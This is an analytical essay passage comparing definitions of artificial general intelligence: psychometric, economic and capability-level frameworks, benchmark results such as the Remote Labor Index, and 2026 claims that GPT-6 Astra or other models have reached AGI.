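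The factor may also be getting weaker. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onward, when companies began to sell models that reason at length. The later group contained only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

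### Whether a machine has the same parts

Even in people, factor analysis can find only abilities in which individuals differ. A survey of how healthy adults' bodies differ would pick out height and strength but miss the importance of having two legs, because nearly everyone has them. Similarly, almost any adult can tell that a distant car is bigger than it looks in a picture, so testing this would hardly distinguish one adult from another. Yet Legg said this was one of the tasks AI systems got wrong. A list based on human differences could therefore leave out abilities that people take for granted and machines lack.

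Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by including questions about common sense and everyday images. The studies of patients give Burnell and colleagues an additional safeguard, because a patient who loses one ability after brain damage and keeps the rest can reveal an ability that all healthy people share.

Abilities that correlate in people may also group differently in machines. After removing the common factor from his five benchmarks, Krakauer found that scores in competition mathematics correlated with scores in advanced science, while scores in primary-school arithmetic correlated with scores in short programming tasks. CHC theory would put both kinds of mathematics under the same broad ability. If the finding holds up, "mathematics" may be a poor category for describing what language models can do.

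The evidence is thin so far. Competition mathematics and advanced science were the harder tests, and many models already scored highly on the easier two, so the tests may have grouped by difficulty instead of by the kind of thinking they require. Krakauer also emphasises that most of the correlations left after removing the common factor were negative, averaging −0.24. But all five tests contributed almost equally to that factor, and removing such a factor from five tests produces an average of about −0.25 almost regardless of the data.

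*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes much further, claiming that any common factor in language models shares nothing with human g. It presents this as a theorem but largely assumes it. Its more concrete evidence is that eight models all got full marks on a 50-question knowledge test. It calculates that this would happen by chance about once in 10^120 attempts, but that figure assumes the models guessed every answer at random. A simpler explanation is that the questions were too easy to tell the models apart.

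Human categories can still serve as a checklist. If an AGI must be able to do whatever people can do, testers can test human abilities one at a time without assuming that the machine's abilities divide the same way. The categories are less reliable for explaining why a machine fails or predicting what it will do next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and in people poor working memory does tend to limit reasoning. But GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning with only 4 for working memory and 0 for memory storage, so the same limits may not apply to it. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown how a weakness in each faculty would affect a system's real-world performance.

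### Human-level or humanlike

Google DeepMind's framework uses people as the basis for both its list of faculties and the level a machine must reach. But Burnell and colleagues assess only capabilities, so their standard is human-level without being humanlike. A machine could do well on memory, for example, with nothing in it that resembled a hippocampus. The framework also allows for abilities that people lack. A language model takes in text directly, without seeing letters on a page, and the framework requires only that an AGI understand the text at least as well as a person reading it would.

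Hendrycks and colleagues care more about how a system performs a task. They want to know whether it has "the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have", and they distrust tasks that it might solve by using another strategy to compensate for a missing ability. For example, they have graders switch off internet search for the common-sense questions, and they deny that searching a database can replace a memory of one's own experience.

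But people use compensating strategies too. Someone with a poor memory may keep a diary, which works for many purposes. If a machine's substitute for memory fails during a project lasting several weeks, testers can count that failure against the machine without considering how the substitute works. Rejecting a substitute that never failed, however, would amount to requiring a humanlike mind.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools. They accept that this has a drawback, because a system that looks up a historical date demonstrates search rather than memory.

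The imitator and the collection fail under both frameworks because they cannot learn. The nonhuman learner also fails, because it cannot hold a conversation and the lists include reading, writing and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues justify their list by saying that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would probably be unable to do some tasks that most people can do. That is a good reason to deny that the nonhuman learner is human-level in every respect, but it does not show that the learner lacks general intelligence, because there may be just as many tasks that it can learn and people cannot. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to develop abilities that do not fit their list and hope to include them in later versions, but a system that lacked one of the human abilities would still fail, however many of these others it had.

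## Doing human work: economic definitions and levels of AGI

A machine could lack one of the ten faculties on Burnell and colleagues' list and still do most of the work people are paid to do. Some researchers and companies therefore define AGI only by the work a machine can do.

### The employment test

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably measures their progress, whereas the Turing test gives no credit for partial success. Machines also don't need to hide their strengths to pass the employment test.

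Nilsson argued that a machine with human-level intelligence could automate most paid tasks. A large enough set of special-purpose programs could also automate them, so this ability doesn't prove human-level intelligence. Nilsson wanted researchers to instead build general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as people do. But his test measures only whether the jobs get done, so the special-purpose programs would pass it.

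### OpenAI's charter, clause by clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but most of these terms are open to interpretation.

The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" does not specify how much supervision a machine may need. Even someone who hires a human designer writes a brief, answers questions and checks the result. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from capability, and describe six levels that run from a person doing everything, through the machine as tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. An owner might keep a very capable machine at the consultant level for safety. It therefore makes more sense to read "autonomous" as "able to work alone" than as a description of how people use a system. If it described use, that machine would become an AGI on the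 day its owner stopped supervising it, with no change in its abilities.

"Systems" is plural, so the charter does not clearly require one machine to do all the work.

"Outperform humans" could mean doing better than the average worker, the best worker or a whole team, and "better" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A program that drafts a slightly worse contract than a lawyer, but does it in three seconds for a few cents, outperforms the lawyer on speed and cost. If the comparison allows the human workers to use AI tools too, the standard rises whenever those tools improve.

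"Most" could refer to jobs, tasks, hours or money. Suppose an economy has 60 clerks who earn $40,000 each and 40 engineers who earn $100,000 each. A machine that outperforms all the clerks and none of the engineers has taken over 60 per cent of the jobs but only 37.5 per cent of the wages.

"Economically valuable work" seems to include plumbing and nursing, which would require robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant, since it wrote the definition in 2018, when it still had the division. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

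OpenAI has also used a looser definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines an AGI as a system "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. This vagueness is acceptable in a mission statement, but OpenAI also made AGI a term in a contract.

### AGI as a contract term

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial definition in 2023. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, the maximum its earliest investors could receive.

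Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it has little to do with generality. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. An AGI might make hardly any profit if several companies had one and competed on price.

Under new terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October of that year, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service, would also last only until AGI. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even for models developed after AGI.

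The expert panel made sense because OpenAI stood to gain financially from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. But the announcement did not define AGI, so the experts would have had to decide whether to use the charter's definition and, if they did, what "most" work meant.

No panel had to rule before the companies changed the agreement again in April 2026, replacing the AGI condition, which was hard to verify, with dates and a payment cap. Microsoft (2026) described the payments as continuing until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause had gone. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026),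 OpenAI no longer has any formal duty to announce whether it has reached AGI.

### How much paid work AI can do

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the website Upwork. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of work, worth more than $140,000. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI.

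The system gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. One project is to redesign an engagement ring with a different stone, and another is to animate an advertisement for a tree-care company to match a recorded voice. Human judges then compare the result with what the freelancer delivered. The system's score, called the "automation rate", is the percentage of projects on which the judges consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

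The best system scored 2.5 per cent when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8 per cent. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent on the 10 November leaderboard, compared with 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

The rise is only partly due to better models. The earliest systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

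The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent from the human judges. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen block. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents still do badly.

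AI scores much higher on OpenAI's own test, GDPval, than on the Remote Labor Index. Experts from 44 occupations wrote GDPval's 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment, and other experts compare the AI's answer with a professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February the judges preferred the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in 60 per cent of comparisons and called another 14 per cent a tie. The best score on the Remote Labor Index at the time was 4 per cent.

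Taken literally, the GDPval result means that an AI outperformed professionals at most of a broad sample of economically valuable tasks. It does not show that the AI could do most of their jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks in both tests come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, and the system never has to ask a client what they want. They expect high scores to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

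There may be no obvious moment when machines pass the halfway mark. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 judgements from experienced workers on how well AI did more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually and broadly, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks.

### Six principles

Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, wrote *Levels of AGI* partly in response to definitions like the charter's. Economic value at least offers something to measure, they grant, but it may not cover everything that intelligence involves. They raise similar objections to other definitions among the nine they review:

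- Marcus proposed five tasks, including following a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and would count a machine that managed at least three. Morris and colleagues doubt that passing would be enough.
- Mustafa Suleyman proposed a version of the million-dollar test in which an AI starts with $100,000 and has several months. They consider this narrower than the charter, and risky because it rewards nothing but profit.
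- Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGIs because they could do so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues reply that a system also has to do the tasks reliably.

From the review they draw six principles for a definition of AGI:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it.
2. Consider both how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them.
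3. Require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
4. Judge what the system could do, even if nobody has put it to work.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, whether or not they pay for them.
6. Define stages on the way to AGI, not just a single endpoint.

The principle of judging capabilities, not processes, does the most to separate human-level from humanlike. It also rules out rejecting the collection merely because it consists of thousands of separate programs. Morris and colleagues can still reject the collection because it cannot learn new skills.

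*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) groups *Levels of AGI* with accounts that start from seemingly neutral aims, such as giving researchers a common language. The doubt about neutrality is fair at least for the fifth principle in *Levels of AGI*, because people value different tasks and someone has to choose among them.

### The grid

Morris and colleagues rate a system by its performance and by whether it is narrow or general. The examples are theirs, from September 2023.

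| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | Paid online workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
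| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches most earlier definitions, including Legg's. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter at the Exceptional level, which assumes that "outperform humans" means outperforming nearly all of them. Employers might replace workers before then, because a machine no better than the median worker could take that worker's job if it cost less. Morris and colleagues also expect job losses earlier, at the Expert level.

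The percentiles apply to one task at a time, so an overall rating also depends on how many tasks a system must do that well. In explaining the grid, Morris and colleagues require this performance on "most" tasks. Later they expect the necessary share to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent, since people are inconsistent too. A machine that reached the median on 60 per cent of tasks would meet the first standard but not the second. They also leave open which tasks to include and whether any of them, such as learning a new skill, should be required.

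The emulation would rank below nearly all skilled adults at tasks such as translating Hungarian or preparing a company's accounts, because the average adult whose brain it copies cannot do them. If the list contained many such specialised tasks, the emulation would be only an Emerging AGI.

### Placing Claude Fable 5.2

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model that led the Remote Labor Index in November took 30 hours during testing to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Very few mathematicians could do that at all, so the model seems to be at least Exceptional on this task.

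Its score on the freelance projects is harder to convert into a level. A machine as good as the median freelancer on every project would match or beat a randomly chosen freelancer about half the time. Fable 5.2 did so 41.3 per cent of the time, which suggests it is a little below Competent. But Brand and Burnham note that each freelancer in the test had at least 2,000 hours of work on Upwork, so these freelancers may have been better than the median. An average can also hide large differences between types of job. According to Welingelichte Kringen, AI does best at jobs such as sound effects, logos and reports, and worst at those with many files that have to be consistent with each other, such as building plans.

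Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and he concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. His standard is close to Competent AGI, except that it excludes dealing with other people. He acknowledges that in most jobs, using a computer is just one task among many.

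Emerging AGI is the safer label on this evidence, though the model is Competent or better at many tasks. Someone who judged it mainly on short written tasks like GDPval's could defend Competent. Someone who required it to learn a job over several months would need evidence that neither test provides. The Emerging AGI label is also a poor measure of progress, since Morris and colleagues gave it to ChatGPT in 2023.

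### Whether work is the right measure

Economic value is an unstable standard for AGI because automation changes prices. Suppose people spend $60 million a year on translation and $40 million on nursing, and a machine then learns to translate better than any person. At the old prices, it outperforms people at 60 per cent of economically valuable work. If competition cuts the price of translation by 95 per cent and nothing else changes, people spend only $3 million on translation. The machine's share of valuable work drops to 7 per cent, which puts it further from AGI by this standard even though it translates as well as before.

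Something like this may be happening on Upwork. Huxiu (2026), in *AI冲击自由职业小额合同*, reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in the year to early 2026, while the average income from each fell by 13 per cent. In 2025, postings fell by 32 per cent for writing jobs and by 20 per cent for translation. Demand has also moved towards other work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours.

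A definition could avoid the problem by fixing a date, for example by counting only the work that people did for pay in 2018, at 2018 wages. But a fixed list goes out of date. Most American workers in 1800 were farmers, and machines such as combine harvesters and milking machines now do much of what they did by hand. Nobody would call those machines a step towards general intelligence.

Definitions based on paid work also leave out much of what people use their minds for, such as bringing up children, keeping friends or learning an instrument for pleasure. Morris and colleagues suggest that the market may reward some of these abilities indirectly, since a novelist needs creativity and a chief executive needs emotional intelligence. But people do not become less intelligent when they retire, and how much an ability earns depends on how many other people have it.

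The imagined machines show how far the economic definitions depart from generality. The collection passes Nilsson's test and would need to be only slightly better to meet the charter's definition, yet it cannot learn a new card game. The emulation can learn one, but it fails the charter's definition because an exact copy of an average adult does not outperform humans. The imitator cannot learn a trade and fails both. Whether the nonhuman learner passes depends on a fact about the economy, namely how much paid work requires conversation.

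Defenders of economic definitions can reply that most people who ask when AGI will arrive want to know what it will do to jobs, wealth and power. *Beyond the Turing Test*, a post on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, frames the question about AI as whether it can "hold down a job". A clerk who loses her job to a collection of narrow systems is no better off than one who loses it to a general intelligence. For someone planning pensions or retraining, a count of the jobs machines can do is more useful than a score for learning efficiency.

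The reply is a good reason to measure work, but even a forecaster needs to know more than how many jobs a machine can do today. If the collection of programs took over all existing work, displaced workers could move into new kinds of job until somebody wrote programs for those too. A machine that learned new jobs as quickly as people do would compete for those jobs as soon as they appeared. The two machines could score the same on the employment test this year but affect wages very differently ten years later.

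## Whether AGI has arrived: one system under several definitions

Whether Claude Fable 5.2 ranks as Emerging or Competent depends on which tasks a grader includes. In a February 2026 Nature article, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that such details no longer matter because the best language models are already past any reasonable threshold. Their fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Seven months later, executives at OpenAI and Nvidia made a similar claim about one model, GPT-6 Astra.

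### The argument that current models qualify

According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They don't believe anyone can draw an exact line, so they work from clear cases. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, however good it is at sums. Their argument has four steps:

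1. A system has general intelligence if it performs well enough in enough different domains, and the clear cases show roughly what is enough.
2. It does not have to be perfect, master every field, work the way a brain does or surpass people.
3. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models supply more of this evidence than anyone asks of an individual person.

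Johnson describes three tiers of evidence behind the last step. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle, expert tier includes olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have reached the lower two, and few people reach the third.

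The argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, points out that when people judge a stranger's intelligence, they already know the stranger has a human brain. A little evidence is enough to judge a person because human abilities tend to go together, as IQ tests assume, but a machine has to show each ability separately.

That is a reason to test machines more widely, but it doesn't show what the tests would find. Maudlin goes further and denies that any output could be enough to establish intelligence, since a huge look-up table like Block's could produce the same output. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, but he adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good outputs without being that large. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

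According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived even earlier, with the first large language models, because predicting the next word takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser notes that people can lose their speech to brain damage and still be able to play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

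### World models, agency, bodies and errors

Critics often say language models have no internal model of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By this standard, a system has a world model if it can predict that a dropped bottle would break on concrete but survive on a pillow. Ali Hasan objects at Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues ignore Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. If Searle is right, giving correct answers doesn't show that a system understands them.

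A definition that concerns only capabilities can set Searle's objection aside, but it still requires correct answers. In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one reader mentioned tests by Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label some body parts. The models drew the animal well, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. Another reader blamed the way developers attach image software to language models, and expected developers to fix the problem in one to three years.

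On agency, Chen and colleagues concede that the models do not form independent goals and usually act only when a user sets a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even though it spoke only when consulted. Will Conner, another reader of Daily Nous, finds this argument much too hasty. He says it is plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. These two requirements are separable, since AIXI, the best possible agent on Legg and Hutter's measure, is given its goal from outside. Adaptive pursuit of a goal is harder to do without, because anyone who learns a job has to keep at it for months, even if an employer chose the job.

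Chen and colleagues also deny that intelligence requires a body, and they call the contrary view anthropocentric. They argue that nobody would call an alien unintelligent because it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his mind. Daniel Story replies that their own starting definition is anthropocentric, since it is about the tasks humans can do, some of which involve controlling a body. He is right about the wording, but Chen and colleagues could answer him by explicitly excluding physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do.

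On errors, they reply that people have false memories and cognitive biases too. But people often know when they are unsure. A Daily Nous reader suggests that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her answers might be wrong, and that a language model's mistakes are much harder to predict.

Chen and colleagues give their least satisfactory answer to the objection that language models need far more examples than children do. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but if both players then took up Go, the fast learner would probably soon be ahead. Chollet's definition is meant to measure this difference.

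Leaving out learning has odd results for the imagined machines. The imitator can't learn anything, but it would reach the same two tiers as the models if its conversation were expert enough. The collection would too, if its thousands of programs count as one system. The emulation qualifies because it has the abilities of an average adult, who is a clear case of general intelligence. Chen and colleagues don't require a machine to resemble people, but most of the evidence they accept comes from conversation and examinations, so the nonhuman learner might fail for lack of evidence.

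### The published replies

In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison of the human mind and language models as two black boxes. Scientists do not fully understand how the mind produces behaviour, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next token, a word or part of one. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do, without appealing to intelligence. To establish AGI, Vannacci argues, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

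This sets a standard that no well-understood machine could meet. People would fail it too if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also does not explain why it solves one problem and fails another. Bergen makes a related point to Johnson, that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a longer version of another reply in Nature. They argue that high benchmark scores are weak evidence of flexibility, partly because companies train for the tests. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, though nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

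Their most useful evidence comes from a comparison of how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the text they received stated the uncertainty. The comparison measured the kind of difference that readers at Daily Nous had guessed at.

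Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing about history. They say that AGI originally meant robust competence in a wide range of environments, and that later accounts weakened it, some by equating it with economically useful work. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was already largely about work. They also cite forecasts of small economic gains from AI, but gains could be small even if the machines are capable, because firms can be slow to adopt them.

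Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to treat thoughtful-looking text as proof of thought, because engineers optimise language models to produce such text. This is a good objection to relying on conversation, but it has less force where the result can be checked independently of how it reads. Salvaggio accepts, for example, that code either runs or doesn't.

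### Two executives and their critics

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought the company had reached AGI but left others to decide for themselves (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Five months earlier, he had put himself "70 to 80% there" (Buntz, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, 2026).

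Sources disagree about whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The Next Web attributes to him OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans", while AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds that he specified none. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment everybody would recognise. He also called it a detail whether a system stores memories in its trained weights or in written notes, as long as it can learn from and adapt to its users. Hendrycks and colleagues would disagree, because they reject such substitutes for memory.

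Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted on 6 September, without hedging or defining the term, that "AGI has arrived." He had said the same in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, but there, Fortune (2026) reported, Fridman had asked whether an AI could build a company worth $1 billion. Huang added that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that his September post did not mention the $1 billion test. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that whether Astra could pass it is still "a hypothetical". Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These ties don't make Huang wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence beyond his statement.

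According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He pointed instead to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed. They would take success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. The objection is fair for the screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adults could write, but a system could fail two tasks and still meet the threshold.

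Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster. This is an odd argument against AGI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be well above the typical adult. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much the models have to read. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people do after reading far less.

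The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". His example was moving his old playlists to Spotify, which took three hours of supervision, but he had used GPT-5.6, an earlier model. His better evidence comes from interest rates. He argues that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth sharply, real interest rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth, and Astra's release barely moved them. He also cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term Treasury yields have on average fallen slightly around major releases. But interest rates reflect what investors expect to happen to the economy, and that depends on prices, regulation and how fast firms change as well as on how general the machines are.

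### Astra under each definition

The AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September. The Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra's results against many of the tests researchers have proposed. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Astra had no results for some of the proposed abilities. For Turing's imitation game, the Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

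The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. A laboratory may have several impressive systems but no single system that can do everything they can do between them. OpenAI, for example, said that its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra had helped to formalise and verify it.

The table below compares Astra with the definitions above. The verdicts are judgements based on public evidence, and "not shown" means that nobody has done the tests that could settle the matter.

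| Definition | What it requires | Evidence about Astra | Verdict | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Rival the brain, acquire general knowledge and do almost any industrial or military work | Strong results in several kinds of computer work | Not shown | Most of that work |
| Universal intelligence | No threshold, only a score | Success in unfamiliar games | None possible | The score, which nobody can compute |
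| Legg's minimal AGI | No gap in what people can typically do | Legg said in September that it was too early to declare AGI | Not met, in his view | The search for failures |
| Hassabis | All the cognitive capabilities of the human mind | He wrote that month that current systems still fail at some basic tasks | Not met, in his view | The Einstein test |
| Turing test | Judges cannot tell it from a person | An older model passed for human in 73% of short games | Probably met in short games, open in long ones | Any games with Astra |
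| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, 62.7% with the other | Not shown | Skills outside the games |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 | Probably not met | Astra's score in all ten |
| Burnell and colleagues | No threshold, only a profile of ten faculties | No published profile | None possible | The profile |
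| Nilsson and OpenAI's charter | Do most paid work (Nilsson) or outdo people at it (OpenAI) | Equalled or beat freelancers on 20.8% of projects | Probably not met | Whole jobs, physical work |
| Competent AGI | Reach the median of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks | Far above it in mathematics, apparently below it in freelance work | Emerging, with a case for Competent | Percentiles for most tasks |
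| Chen and colleagues | Enough breadth and depth, judged by clear cases | Expert results in several fields | Met | Little that they would require |

Astra clearly qualifies as AGI only under the definition from Chen and colleagues. But few of the other verdicts are based on a test that Astra took and failed. In most rows, nobody has run the test yet, and in two rows the evidence comes from older models. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that rising benchmark scores cannot show that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence when the available benchmarks do not cover them all.

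It is risky to judge one version of a model by evidence about another, even when the versions are close. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He had thought this weakness was gone. Most of the feedback he collected was negative.

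### From AGI to superintelligence

By late November some of the argument had moved on to superintelligence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported the problem as solved, but Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reported that he did not say which model he meant or offer specific evidence. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote more cautiously that superintelligence "is arriving".

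LeCun answered Musk that no AI system could yet drive a car in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. One reply was that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training. Chollet's formula would count those years as prior knowledge, but it would also count the billions of hours of driving data that LeCun says developers have.

A correct proof would be strong evidence that a system had reached Chen and colleagues' highest tier, and perhaps that it had the kind of creativity Hassabis wants to test. It would be little evidence that the system met Legg's standard for minimal AGI, because a machine can miss that standard by failing at something any adult can do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

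### Forecasts of different things

Forecast dates for AGI also vary with the definition. In late July 2026, before Astra's release, the community forecast on the site Metaculus was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker standard includes a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger one includes a longer and more hostile Turing test, and the robotic skill to assemble a model car. Each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, so much of the four-year gap probably reflects their different criteria.

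The Forecasting Research Institute used a far more demanding definition of AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). A system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert put its arrival at 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) at 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so they would be later if they included the chance that it doesn't.

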